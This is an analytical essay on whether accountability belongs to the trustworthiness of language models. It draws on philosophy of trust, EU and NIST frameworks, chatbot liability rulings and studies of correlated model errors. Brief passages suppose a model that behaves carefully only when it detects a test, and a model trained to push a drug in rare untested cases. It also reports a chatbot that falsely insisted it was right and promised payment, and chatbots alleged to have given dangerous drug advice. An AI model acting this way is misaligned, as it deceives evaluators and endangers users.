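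Suppose a clerk who types dosage labels in a hospital pharmacy is careless by nature, but his manager checks every label and fires people for errors, so he makes almost none. Philosophers disagree about whether he is trustworthy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Margaret Urban Walker thinks trustworthiness depends on whether people do what they should, and is compatible with many motives, including "fear of penalties for poor performance". O'Neill's three standards also seem to allow the clerk to be trustworthy while the checks last, but if motivation counts too, he probably isn't.

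Neither verdict about the clerk makes accountability part of trustworthiness. If he is trustworthy, the checks are only the cause of his trustworthiness, as the audits were for Pritchard's tax adviser. If he isn't, he is accountable without being trustworthy.

For the fourth case, suppose a company releases an open-weight language model, which anyone can download and run, and it answers questions about medicines very accurately. The company then closes. The woman runs a copy on her own laptop, so there is no provider left to question and no other organisation deploying the model. If accountability is part of trustworthiness, the model became less trustworthy on the day the company closed, although its answers stayed the same.

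A defender of accountability could reasonably say that "trustworthy" works like "under guarantee", which stops being true of a watch when its maker goes out of business. But the woman wants to know whether to believe what the model tells her about her medicines, and she has lost only the possibility of a remedy.

She may lose more later, as new drugs make the model's answers outdated. That is a reason to have someone maintain it, and perhaps to hold them accountable for doing so, but a volunteer who updated it without owing anyone an explanation would also solve the problem.

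O'Neill's own standards fit this case less well than the others, because honesty concerns what someone claims, and it is disputed whether a model claims anything. Someone who thinks only an honest speaker can be trustworthy will deny that the model is trustworthy. But their objection is that the model lacks honesty, and it would still lack honesty if the company came back. Someone who accepts functional norms can call the model trustworthy because it still performs its function.

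### The merchant who kept the money

The clerk's case raises a wider question about people who behave well out of self-interest. The political theorist Russell Hardin thinks trustworthiness usually amounts to this. On his view, you are trustworthy to someone in a particular matter if it is in your interest to act in theirs, typically because you want the relationship to continue. He says that your interest then *encapsulates* theirs. A pharmacist who wants a customer to come back has a reason to care whether his advice makes her ill.

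If Hardin is right, sanctions could be part of trustworthiness, since the threat of losing money or a licence gives someone an interest in doing what others need. His account also seems to suit companies, which often care about their customers because they want to keep them.

Jones's objection, in *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, uses one of Hardin's own examples, from Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*. An army officer lends army funds to a merchant called Trifonov, and both of them profit. When the officer's posting ends, Trifonov keeps the money and denies they ever had an arrangement. Jones thinks Trifonov was only ever pursuing his own profit, which for a time required him to act as if he were responding to the officer's dependence on him.

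Hardin could answer that Trifonov was trustworthy until the posting ended and then stopped being so. A friend who helps you out of affection may also stop if the affection fades, and we don't conclude that she was never trustworthy. If the objection were only that self-interest might end, it would count against almost every motive.

But Jones's test for fear removes only the threat and leaves the fear. Someone who is still afraid of you, but knows that you won't find out this time, has no reason left to do what you are counting on them to do. A friend who still cares about you, but would get no reward for helping, still has a reason to help, because you need her. The merchant is like the frightened person, because he had no reason to repay the officer once repayment stopped being profitable.

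The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has another objection to Hardin. A sexist employer treats the women who work for him well, but only to keep them around so that he can daydream about having sex with them. They don't know that he is violating their interest in not being objectified. Hardin's account seems to count him as trustworthy. It could also count a chatbot's provider as trustworthy when the provider wants only to keep its customers, even though such a provider has little reason to correct mistakes they never notice.

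Jones's argument is a good reason to deny that trustworthiness consists in responding to sanctions, but it doesn't show that a person can be trustworthy without being subject to them. Someone who thinks accountability is necessary can agree that the best pharmacists never think about the tribunal and still hold that there must be one. The case against that claim rests on the anonymous pharmacologist and the abandoned model, not on Trifonov.

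The argument also applies awkwardly to language models. Developers may penalise a model for false answers during training, but the model can go on giving accurate answers after training and the penalties have ended. In that respect it is more like someone who learned good habits from a strict teacher than someone who is still afraid of her. A model that gave careful answers only while it detected signs of a test would be closer to Trifonov.

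### Invitations and demands

The moral philosopher Stephen Darwall separates trust from accountability in another way. He classes trust as a *second-personal* attitude, one in which we address somebody as "you". According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Philosophy of Trust*, he thinks most such attitudes presuppose that people have authority over each other and can hold each other accountable, but that trust does not.

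*Trust, love, and accountability*, a research project post from the University of Geneva, explains Darwall's view by comparing trust with a promise. If a man promises to drive his neighbour home and then doesn't, she can demand a reason and blame him. Suppose instead that he made no promise, but she trusts him to drive her home because he has done so before. If he goes somewhere else this time, Darwall thinks she can't blame him or resent it. By trusting him, she invited him to treat her dependence as a reason to drive her, but she gained no right to insist. Darwall compares this to love, which also leaves us open to another person without entitling us to make demands.

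By Jones's pairing principle, if trust doesn't involve authority to hold someone accountable, whatever makes trust fitting needn't include accountability either. The neighbour was right to trust the man if he would treat her reliance as a good reason to drive her home, whether or not she could complain if he didn't.

The example is open to dispute, though. Hawley would say that a woman can't trust or distrust her neighbour to drive her home if he has made no commitment to do so. She can merely rely on him, as you rely on the colleague who keeps bringing too much lunch. If Hawley is right, Darwall has described a warm form of reliance, not trust. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his later book, *The Heart & Its Attitudes*, raises a related doubt about whether calling such an attitude "second-personal" adds anything to calling it reciprocal, once Darwall removes the authority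 to make demands.

The Geneva project gives a counterexample from the COVID-19 pandemic. In it, you share a small office with a colleague who takes off her mask at her desk. You don't object, because she has always been careful and you trust her not to be infectious. At the end of the day she says she feels dizzy and mentions that she recently went to a party where none of the 50 guests wore masks. You are especially vulnerable to infection, and she knew you were trusting her. It seems right that you can demand an explanation, and it would be wrong of her to shrug. The post's conclusion is that trust, especially at work, is closer to justice than to love.

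You have a right to an explanation, but that right may not come from your trust. Suppose you had distrusted her from the start and stayed in the room only because you had nowhere else to work. She would still have owed you a warning, because she was putting you in danger. Customers can likewise demand that a pharmacist explain his advice whether or not they trust him, because the demand rests on his role. So the example shows that people who trust each other often owe each other explanations, which Darwall can accept.

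### Obligations that someone can call in

A better reply to the separation starts from Darwall's own theory of obligation. In *from the second person*, an interview with 3:AM Magazine, he says that moral rights just are what people have "the authority to claim or demand from one another", and that morality by its nature involves accountability. He can keep accountability out of trust only because he keeps obligation out of it. If a trustworthy person owes something to the person who trusts her, that obligation makes her accountable, because the other person can demand what she owes and ask her to explain if she doesn't provide it.

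Many accounts do include an obligation of this kind. Cogley thinks that when we trust people, we believe they owe us goodwill. *Betraying Trust* tries to explain the complaint "But I trusted you" by showing how trust can create a distinctive obligation that it is a betrayal to break. Clark (2024) argues in a doctoral thesis that the trustworthiness we want from businesses is largely a response to an obligation they take on when they offer their reliability as a reason. A provider that advertises its chatbot as a dependable source of drug information would take on such an obligation to the woman with the two medicines.

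The reply doesn't apply to every account. A functional norm sets a standard for a machine without implying that the machine owes anything to anyone. The reply also doesn't apply to Jones's account, because she requires only that trustworthy people *treat* someone's reliance as a compelling reason. She is officially neutral on whether it is one, though she thinks it sometimes isn't. For example, a criminal can be trustworthy to his accomplices without owing them his help.

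Even for the accounts it applies to, the reply is weaker than it seems, because having the right to demand something is different from being able to get it. If you lend money to a stranger who disappears, he still owes you the money even though you can't find him to demand it. Similarly, the pharmacologist on the anonymous website may owe her readers an explanation if she gives bad advice, but they can't question her and nobody can impose consequences on her, so she is not accountable on Bovens's definition.

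A right to demand an explanation can be meaningful even if nothing can follow from it. For example, a nurse who lies to a dying man about his treatment wrongs him by violating his right to the truth, even if she is certain to get away with it.

So an account built on obligations has to include one part of answerability, the source's duty to give people reasons, but it doesn't have to include a court, regulator or other forum that can enforce that duty. The two makers whose chatbots give identical answers may both owe their users an explanation for a mistake, even if courts can compel only one of them to give one. On such an account, that difference alone doesn't make one maker more trustworthy than the other.

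People also can't always demand what they are owed. Parents owe their baby care, but the baby can't demand it. Darwall's supporters could correctly reply that other people can demand it on the baby's behalf, but then the person who relies on someone need not be the person who can call them to account.

The reply raises a harder problem for chatbots than for people. If trustworthiness requires owing something to the user, a chatbot that can't owe anything isn't trustworthy, however good its answers are. A court or regulator couldn't fix this by making the provider pay for the chatbot's mistakes, because that would make the provider accountable while the chatbot still owed the user nothing.

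### When nobody can see who is honest

The second, more practical reply starts from O'Neill's admission that it is hard to find out who is trustworthy, because untrustworthy people always have to hide what they are to succeed. A pharmacist who recommends whatever earns him the most commission will sound as sincere as an honest one. If customers can't observe honesty, they may have no way to identify a trustworthy source without institutions that inspect sources and punish deception. A definition of trustworthiness that leaves out accountability might then describe a quality that nobody could detect.

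Suppose there are 100 sources of advice about medicines. Sixty are honest and right 99 percent of the time, and 40 are dishonest and right 70 percent of the time, but they all look the same to the woman. The results depend on whether anyone inspects them and how well:

| | Honest sources she could choose | Dishonest sources she could choose | Average chance of a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inspection | 60 | 40 | 87.4% |
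| Good inspection, choosing only from those that pass | 57 | 4 | 97.1% |
| Bad inspection, choosing only from those that pass | 36 | 36 | 84.5% |

If a wrong answer would hurt her nine times as much as a right answer would help, she needs a source that is right more than 90 percent of the time. Without an inspection, she should ignore all 100 sources, even though 60 are excellent. With a good inspection, she can safely use any that pass. A bad inspection might favor sources with confident paperwork over those that admit uncertainty. She would then do worse by choosing a certified source than by choosing at random, which is O'Neill's point about the ability to judge.

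The good inspection would be very valuable to her. Thomas Simpson argues in his 2023 book *Trust* that trust should normally rest on reasons to believe the other person will be trustworthy, according to a review in *Philosophy in Review* (2025). If so, in the first row she shouldn't trust any of the sources, and in the second she can.

However, the inspection didn't make the 60 honest sources honest. They gave the same advice in all three rows of the table. We can call an inspection bad, or say that the good one wrongly failed three honest sources, only if a source can be trustworthy regardless of what the inspectors decide. Similarly, an expert's approval doesn't make a wild mushroom edible, even if only experts can tell which mushrooms are safe and nobody should eat one without asking them.

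A defender of the reply could say that trustworthiness isn't like being edible, because we have the concept to help us find people to rely on. Jones herself says that trustworthiness is no use to us unless people signal it reliably, which is why we also want what she calls rich trustworthiness. Where dishonest people can copy every ordinary signal, honest people may need something harder to fake, such as an inspector's certificate, before anyone can believe them.

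This supports the limited conclusion that in some fields, a source can't have rich trustworthiness without help from accountable institutions. Whether it needs that help depends on how easily people can check it. If the woman asks a stranger for directions to the pharmacy, she will soon find out whether they were right, so he can show that he is a good guide without a certificate. Since accountability is necessary only in some fields, it doesn't belong in a general definition of trustworthiness, even of the rich kind.

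Institutions can't completely replace trust. O'Neill writes that "trust-free accountability is a mirage", because people who rely on an inspection have to trust the inspectors and their methods. An inspector's honesty may be as hard to observe as that of the person being inspected. If we could identify honest people only through an accountable institution, we would need a second institution to identify honest inspectors and a third to check the second. Courts, journalists and regulators can partly avoid this regress by checking one another, but somebody still has to judge from other evidence that they aren't all hiding the same thing.

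Some of the evidence also comes from people to whom the source isn't accountable. Anyone can ask the abandoned model thousands of questions about medicines and compare its answers with a good reference book. The testers can't demand an explanation from the model or punish it, and its developer no longer exists, but they can find out how often it is right. They can also repeat the test at any time, because their copy of the model doesn't change. By contrast, a pharmacist might behave better while an inspector is watching, and a company can replace its chatbot the day after a test.

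Such tests can't rule out that a developer trained the model to recommend a particular drug in rare circumstances that no tester thought to try. The woman also has to trust the testers unless she can repeat their work. She would probably be safer if a company were also accountable for the model. But the testers measured properties the model already had.

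## Who answers for what a language model says

Most people who ask a chatbot about medicines use one that a company still runs. Governments and standards bodies have defined trustworthy AI for these companies, and courts have begun to decide who has to pay when a chatbot's answer is wrong.

### Official definitions

The EU's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, written by an expert group, describe trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2023) lists the group's seven requirements: human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, non-discrimination and fairness, societal and environmental well-being, and accountability. In its AI Risk Management Framework, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) similarly says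 that systems should be valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, protective of privacy, and fair.

Accountability isn't part of what "trustworthy" means just because it is on both lists. In its guidelines, the European group expects its principles to conflict sometimes and asks developers to balance them. For example, a developer might reasonably give up some transparency to protect people's privacy. The conditions in a definition can't be traded off like this, just as lengthening two sides of a triangle can't make up for a missing third.

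A defender of the lists could reply that trustworthiness, like health, has several components and comes in degrees. We would then need to know how much each component counts, and for whom. Someone deciding whether to believe an answer about two medicines will care almost entirely about accuracy. A regulator has to think about everyone the system affects, including people who never use it.

The international specification ISO/IEC TS 5723 defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* uses this specification as its benchmark for comparing 43 papers on the subject.

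The word "verifiable" makes evidence part of trustworthiness. On this definition, a chatbot that is always right about medicines isn't trustworthy if nobody can check its accuracy. This makes sense for engineers, whose customers have little use for a quality that nobody can demonstrate, but philosophers distinguish being trustworthy from having evidence of it. The definition also doesn't require accountability, since outsiders can verify the abandoned model's accuracy although nobody has to answer for it.

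The word "expectations" causes more problems. If a provider persuades everyone to expect mistakes, its chatbot meets expectations even when it makes mistakes. Stakeholders can also have conflicting expectations, as a pharmacy chain and its customers might.

### Trustworthiness and acceptable risk

In a 2020 policy paper, the European Commission called lack of trust "a main factor holding back a broader uptake of AI". Its proposal for the AI Act, published the next year, aimed to promote the technology and address its risks.

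Laux and colleagues, who studied that proposal and the use of AI in public services, accuse the EU of conflating trustworthiness with acceptable risk. The proposal banned some uses of AI whose risks the Commission considered unacceptable. Providers of high-risk systems had to reduce the risks to an acceptable level and pass a conformity assessment before selling the systems. The Commission said this assessment would ensure "a high level of trustworthiness", but many providers could carry it out themselves, even though they profit if the system passes.

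On Gambetta's account, trustworthiness and acceptable risk are close, because a source is trustworthy if it is likely enough to be right for us to cooperate with it. But the woman with the two medicines wants to know whether the risk *to her* is low enough, while a regulator wants to know whether society should allow the product. Suppose a chatbot gives 9,900 people good advice that saves them a trip to the pharmacist, and gives bad advice to 100 people with kidney disease. A regulator might find this acceptable if the harm is mild, but the chatbot still isn't trustworthy for people with kidney disease. So the charge of conflating the two is fair even if trustworthiness is only a matter of probability.

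Laux and colleagues also object that the proposal sharply divided systems into trustworthy and untrustworthy at the moment of sale. They argue that people have to establish and maintain trustworthiness through continuing controls, communication and accountability. This is a good argument against judging a system only once, but a weaker one for making accountability part of trustworthiness. Accountability can be necessary for keeping a system trustworthy without being part of what trustworthiness means, just as brushing is necessary for keeping teeth healthy but isn't part of what "healthy" means.

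*Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) explains that once the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, providers will have to keep monitoring those systems after selling them. They will also have to repeat the assessment if they change a system's intended purpose or make an unforeseen change that affects compliance. The paper calls correct functioning the Act's "regulatory proxy for trustworthiness", meaning that a system counts as trustworthy as long as it continues to meet requirements set in advance.

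Many updates will be too small to trigger a new assessment but large enough to affect users. Suppose the woman's chatbot says in March that her two medicines are safe together and in June that they aren't. She can't tell whether the provider has added new research or introduced a fault, so she can no longer rely on her experience of the old version. Ferrario and Hatherley call this *update opacity*. They propose that providers disclose only changes above a certain threshold, since announcing every change would overwhelm users. The threshold could differ between groups of users.

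Compliant high-risk systems will carry the CE mark, the label also used on toys and electrical goods in Europe. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* describes the mark as a shortcut that lets people rely on a certification process they can't inspect. The mark therefore fits the second of O'Neill's two uses of accountability, which is to supply evidence. But it may never appear on the woman's chatbot, because the Act classifies systems as high-risk by their intended purpose, and a general chatbot isn't intended specifically for medical advice.

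### The airline's chatbot

When someone loses something because of a language model's false answer, courts have had to decide whether anyone else should bear the loss, which is a narrower question than what makes AI trustworthy. The candidates are the model, its provider, the organisation that deploys it and the user.

In November 2022, after a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying their tickets. This was wrong, and the answer linked to a page with the correct policy. Moffatt bought tickets for about 1,630 Canadian dollars, and the airline refused a partial refund.

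In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Christopher Rivers, a member of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, ordered the airline to pay 812 dollars, including interest and fees. He found that the airline owed its customer, Moffatt, a duty of care, that the chatbot's statement was misleading, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it, and that this had caused a loss. Someone misled by a pharmacy chain's app about two medicines could try to prove the same five things.

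Air Canada claimed that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. In the decision, Rivers wrote that this argument implied the chatbot was a separate legal entity. People often attribute those words to Air Canada itself, as does Schneier on Security's *AI and Liability*. Rivers replied that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and he saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a company's website against another.

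The decision is a weaker guide to other cases than its fame suggests. According to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault's commentary, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the decision contains little about why the airline was negligent. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked, so it lost the chance to argue that it had trained and tested the chatbot carefully. It also mentioned contract terms without producing them. The commentary notes that later cases will have to determine who is responsible when several companies helped build and run a system.

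### Two defamation cases

A false answer can harm someone other than the person who asked the question. In 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, gave ChatGPT a link to a lawsuit and asked for a summary. It replied that it couldn't open links, but when he kept asking, it produced a summary claiming that the suit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. The real suit contained no such accusation. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) describes his suit as apparently the first over defamation by a chatbot.

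Walters lost on three grounds, set out in Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025). First, Judge Tracie Cason found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the summary as a statement of fact. ChatGPT had warned Riehl that it couldn't read the document, OpenAI's terms warned of errors, and he soon learned that the claim was false. Second, Walters failed to show that OpenAI had been negligent, let alone at fault to the higher standard that American law requires when a public figure sues. Third, he admitted that the summary had done him no harm.

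The first ground depends on what this particular reader knew, so it doesn't show that chatbots never assert anything. The woman with the two medicines has less reason to doubt the answer, and she acts on it. Cason's reasoning about negligence is more relevant to her. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a chatbot that it knew would sometimes make things up. Cason rejected this because it would have made OpenAI liable for false statements however careful it had been. A court that reasoned the same way might decide that the woman's provider had been careful enough and owed her nothing.

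A German court went much further in May 2026, when it ordered Google to stop spreading false claims about two Munich publishers. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reports that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results, had linked the publishers to subscription traps and fraud. The court rejected Google's argument that it was not adopting other people's claims as its own. According to the headnotes in LG München I (2026), the official text of the judgment, the summaries are Google's own content, so Google can't use the legal protections for search engines and hosts. Google has said it will appeal.

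According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, the court had three reasons for its ruling. The summaries used their own words, they contained claims that appeared in none of the sources, and the victims would otherwise have had no legal remedy. Williams and Bayne had raised a problem for treating the provider as the speaker, which was that nobody at the company had chosen to say these things. The court's third reason shows how to avoid that problem, because a court can hold a company responsible on the grounds that somebody should answer for the words, without first deciding whether the company asserted them.

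In *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) welcome the ruling as the accountability that the public needs. They think liability is one of the main ways to demand accuracy from companies, which makes it a cause of accuracy rather than a part of it.

### Promises and warnings

In June 2025 a Chinese user caught a chatbot giving the wrong address for a university campus. The chatbot insisted that it was right, promised to pay him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued and lost in January 2026. Mondaq's *Hangzhou "AI Hallucination" Case* explains that the court didn't regard the chatbot as a legal subject or as the provider's agent, so its promise wasn't binding.

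This is consistent with the Air Canada decision, in which Rivers held the airline responsible for carelessly giving a customer false information, not for breaking a promise. In Hawley's terms, neither case shows that a chatbot can make a commitment, for itself or for its provider.

The Hangzhou court also held that providers of generative AI don't have to guarantee accuracy. They must take reasonable measures to achieve it and warn users clearly that answers may be wrong, with stronger warnings on subjects such as health. Providers everywhere put similar warnings in their terms of use, and courts have treated them differently. Warnings helped OpenAI against Walters. In Munich, Google argued that people know they shouldn't trust AI blindly and can check the links, and the court rejected this defence. The judges observed that the summaries would be much less useful if people had to check every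 one, according to Kumari, in *Who's liable when AI gets it wrong?*

The difference makes some sense given what the reader could learn from each warning. Just before ChatGPT produced the made-up summary, it showed Riehl a message that it couldn't read the document he was asking about, which gave him a specific reason to doubt that answer. The Munich court found nothing in Google's summary to suggest that it was unreliable. A general warning that AI makes mistakes, like the same confidence level on every answer, doesn't help the woman tell which answers to check. If providers could avoid all liability with a general warning, they would have less reason to give her specific ones, which are more useful.

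### Lawsuits over medical advice

Unlike these cases, the suit that Sam Nelson's parents filed in San Francisco on 12 May 2026 concerns physical harm allegedly caused by following a chatbot's advice, according to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Told a 19-Year-Old How to Mix Drugs*. Other claimants have since brought similar cases. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports a man's claim that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit by parents who say that ChatGPT designed a schedule for their daughter to reduce the medicine that was keeping her alive. These are allegations, and OpenAI denies responsibility for Nelson's death.

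In their legal claims against OpenAI, Nelson's parents say that the company sold a defective product, was negligent, and practised medicine without authorisation. The last claim is based on the chatbot's lack of a licence, but is made against the company that supplies it.

OpenAI can't easily argue that the model acted by itself, because a recent California law bars AI companies from blaming a loss on the supposed autonomy of their systems, as Android Authority's *OpenAI faces grim lawsuit over ChatGPT's alleged role in teen overdose* notes. OpenAI may instead point to warnings in the conversations, but reports of the complaint differ on what ChatGPT told Nelson. Scripps News' *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT gave 19-year-old deadly drug advice* reports the allegation that ChatGPT didn't warn him the combination could be dangerous. IBTimes UK writes that ChatGPT called the combination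 potentially risky but never said it could be fatal, and Android Authority adds that ChatGPT reportedly warned him against drinking alcohol as well. A court may have to decide whether a warning that understates a danger counts for or against the company.

### Products and information

In Europe, people in the woman's position may soon have a simpler claim. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies from 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Manufacturers can't exclude this liability by contract, so a disclaimer in the terms of use wouldn't be enough to protect them.

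However, the directive doesn't count information as a product, so it doesn't cover the content of an e-book, for example. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view of the older rules in 2021. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to treat pain by leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. The court ruled that the newspaper wasn't a defective product, because the advice was a service unrelated to the physical paper.

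A chatbot's wrong answer about two medicines can be compared to bad advice given in words or to a faulty blood-sugar meter. A meter that displays the wrong number harms a patient only because she believes it, yet nobody would excuse the manufacturer on the ground that the number was mere information. A chatbot resembles the meter because a fault in how its software produces answers can cause the same kind of error again. The meter seems the better comparison when the provider could have found the fault by testing. Courts haven't yet decided which comparison to follow. The Hangzhou court, applying Chinese law, treated generative AI as a service.

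### Provider, deployer and user

Suppose the woman asks her question in a pharmacy chain's app, which uses another company's model, and the wrong answer makes her ill. Who should be held responsible depends on where the mistake came from.

If the model learned something false about one of the drugs, the provider is in the best position to find and fix the error. The Munich court reasoned similarly when it noted that only Google could correct its system. If the model would have warned her, but the pharmacy chain had instructed it to keep its answers under 50 words, the chain is more at fault. If the app prompted her to list her other medicines and she left out a third one, part of the responsibility is hers. She is less to blame if it never prompted her, because she was using it partly to find out what mattered.

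Often more than one of these things will have gone wrong, and each company can then blame the other. The woman can't see the chain's instructions or the provider's tests, so she may not know whom to sue. It would be fairer to let her claim from the pharmacy chain, whose name is on the app, and leave the chain to recover the provider's share. This would also give the chain a reason to choose its provider carefully. Rivers's decision supports this approach, since Moffatt didn't have to find out who had built Air Canada's chatbot.

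The model can't usefully bear any of the blame, since it has no money to pay damages. It might still help hold others to account. *Designing for Accountable Agents* distinguishes AI systems that are *objects* of accountability, whose behaviour people track and explain, from systems that *participate* in it by giving accounts and demanding them. A model that kept a record of the sources behind its answer and the instructions it had received could help a court divide responsibility between the companies, though the court would want to check that record against the companies' own.

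### Oversight before anyone complains

A court acts only when somebody sues, and a person whom a chatbot has misled about medicines may never connect her illness with its answer. A regulator can act without waiting for her to sue. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on providers of general-purpose models, the kind behind most chatbots. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and fine the provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. This meets Bovens's definition of accountability, because the provider has to answer to the Commission and may face consequences. The accord that American AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary. It may lead to useful checks, but a company doesn't have to answer to a court for breaking it.

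Even the Commission's powers don't guarantee that any particular answer is correct. A provider could comply with every duty the Commission enforces while its chatbot kept making mistakes about rare drug combinations.

### What a provider's accountability reveals

A forum can judge a company without getting much explanation from it, as the tribunal did in Moffatt's case. Air Canada paid for the false answer, but nobody learned what kind of chatbot gave it, how often the chatbot was wrong or how many other customers it had misled. The airline had told Moffatt it would update the chatbot, but the decision doesn't record whether it did.

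What users can learn from a judgement also depends on the kind of liability. A court that considers negligence looks at the company's conduct. In Georgia, OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing false output. That helps to show that OpenAI was careful, but it doesn't show how often ChatGPT was wrong. A careful company can have an inaccurate model if nobody yet knows how to build a better one. A court that considers whether a product is defective has to look more closely at the product, so users would learn more from its judgement about whether to rely on that product.

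The remedy also matters, because damages compensate one person for one answer, while an injunction can prevent others from receiving it. The Munich court backed its order with fines of up to 250,000 euros per violation, so Google has a strong reason to stop its system from repeating those claims about the two publishers. The order doesn't make the summaries more accurate about anyone else. Nelson's parents have asked for a broader remedy, including a halt to ChatGPT Health, the company's health service, until an independent audit is complete. An audit could give users information about the service that a payment to one family couldn't.

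A provider's willingness to accept liability can be evidence to users that it expects few errors. Suppose a provider earns 1 dollar for each answer about medicines and offers to pay 50 dollars for each wrong one. If its chatbot is right 99 percent of the time, the provider pays out an average of 50 cents per answer and still makes money. If the chatbot is right only 90 percent of the time, the provider pays out an average of 5 dollars per answer and loses money.

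But this works only if users notice errors and claim for them. If they claim for one wrong answer in 20, the worse provider pays only 25 cents per answer and can afford to make the same offer. It also has little reason to improve, because raising its accuracy from 90 to 99 percent would save it less than 23 cents per answer, compared with 4.50 dollars if users claimed for every wrong answer. Users asking about medicines are most likely to miss errors about rare combinations, which are also the errors they most need the provider to fix.

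Finally, a company may still have to answer for a model it has retired. OpenAI has retired GPT-4o, the model that Nelson used, and says that its safeguards are now stronger. His mother replied that the company had also called GPT-4o safe. If a court finds that OpenAI was careless with GPT-4o, users will have a reason to doubt its assurances about later models, but they will still need tests to know how often those models are wrong about medicines.

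## When one model answers very many people

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. If each of them asked ChatGPT one factual question a week and 1 percent of the answers were wrong, it would give 12 million wrong answers a week. Both assumptions are only illustrative, because people use chatbots for much besides facts, and measured error rates vary widely with the questions.

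The large number of wrong answers doesn't show that the chatbot is untrustworthy. If the same people had asked pharmacists, teachers and librarians who were also wrong 1 percent of the time, they would have received just as many. The size of the audience matters more for how the errors are distributed and how easily anyone can find them.

### One mistake, many times over

Suppose 10,000 people a week ask whether the same two medicines are safe together. If they ask 1,000 different pharmacists, each with a 1 percent chance of being wrong, about 100 people will get bad advice. Now suppose they all ask one chatbot, which gives everyone the same answer and is wrong about 1 percent of such combinations. The average number of people misled is still 100, but there is a 99 percent chance that the chatbot misleads nobody and a 1 percent chance that it misleads all 10,000.

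For the woman with the two medicines, the chatbot and the pharmacists are equally good. A health ministry might much prefer the pharmacists, because hospitals that could treat 100 extra patients might be unable to treat 10,000. Defining trustworthiness as only the chance of a right answer leaves out this difference. A reliabilist could include it by counting the public among the parties that trust the source, but would then have to consider how errors cluster as well as how common they are.

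Clustering can also make errors easier to correct, because more people can report the same mistake. Suppose each person whom the chatbot misleads has a 1 in 100 chance of noticing and telling the provider. A mistake that reaches 10,000 people will produce about 100 reports, and one repair will fix it for everyone. But a mistake about a rare combination might reach only ten people, even if the chatbot has a large audience, and there is then about a 10 percent chance that anyone reports it.

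Scale causes a different problem for Jones's account, on which a trustworthy source treats a person's reliance as a compelling reason. A pharmacist can spend an extra minute with a customer who seems frail, but a provider has to choose one design for everybody. If having the model ask about kidney disease added ten seconds to each of 100 million conversations a week, it would take up almost 280,000 hours of users' time every week. A provider that compared this total with the harm to a small number of patients might drop the question. That might be the best policy overall, but the provider would have given little weight to those patients' reliance. The more people a provider serves, the more often other users' interests will outweigh any one person's. The conflict would be milder if the model could work out which users needed the question and ask only them.

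### What a second opinion is worth

An obvious precaution is to ask another chatbot. How much this helps depends on whether the two make their mistakes independently.

Suppose *n* sources are equally accurate, and the errors of any two of them have correlation *r*. The correlation is 0 if one source's mistakes give no information about the other's, and 1 if they always go wrong together. If the sources are independent, the average of their answers has a variance 1/*n* as large as that of a single source, so it is more precise. If their errors are correlated, the variance is (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n* times as large, as *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives. The group is then only as precise as this many independent sources:

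*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Five models with a correlation of *r* = 0.6 are equivalent to 5/3.4, or about 1.5, independent models. Adding more models barely helps, because at that correlation the equivalent number can't exceed 1/0.6, or about 1.7.

This figure measures precision, not how likely an agreed answer is to be right. Suppose two chatbots each answer about 90 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both are right 81 percent of the time and both are wrong 1 percent of the time, so an answer they agree on is right almost 99 percent of the time. If *r* is 0.6, both are right 86.4 percent of the time and both are wrong 6.4 percent of the time, so an answer they agree on is right only about 93 percent of the time, not much better than asking one of them. If a mistake would harm the woman 19 times as much as a right answer would help, she needs a source that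 is right more than 95 percent of the time. The chatbots' agreement would meet that threshold if their errors were independent, but not if *r* is 0.6.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with one-third if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually more options per question, they agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with about 13 percent for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often when both were wrong, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

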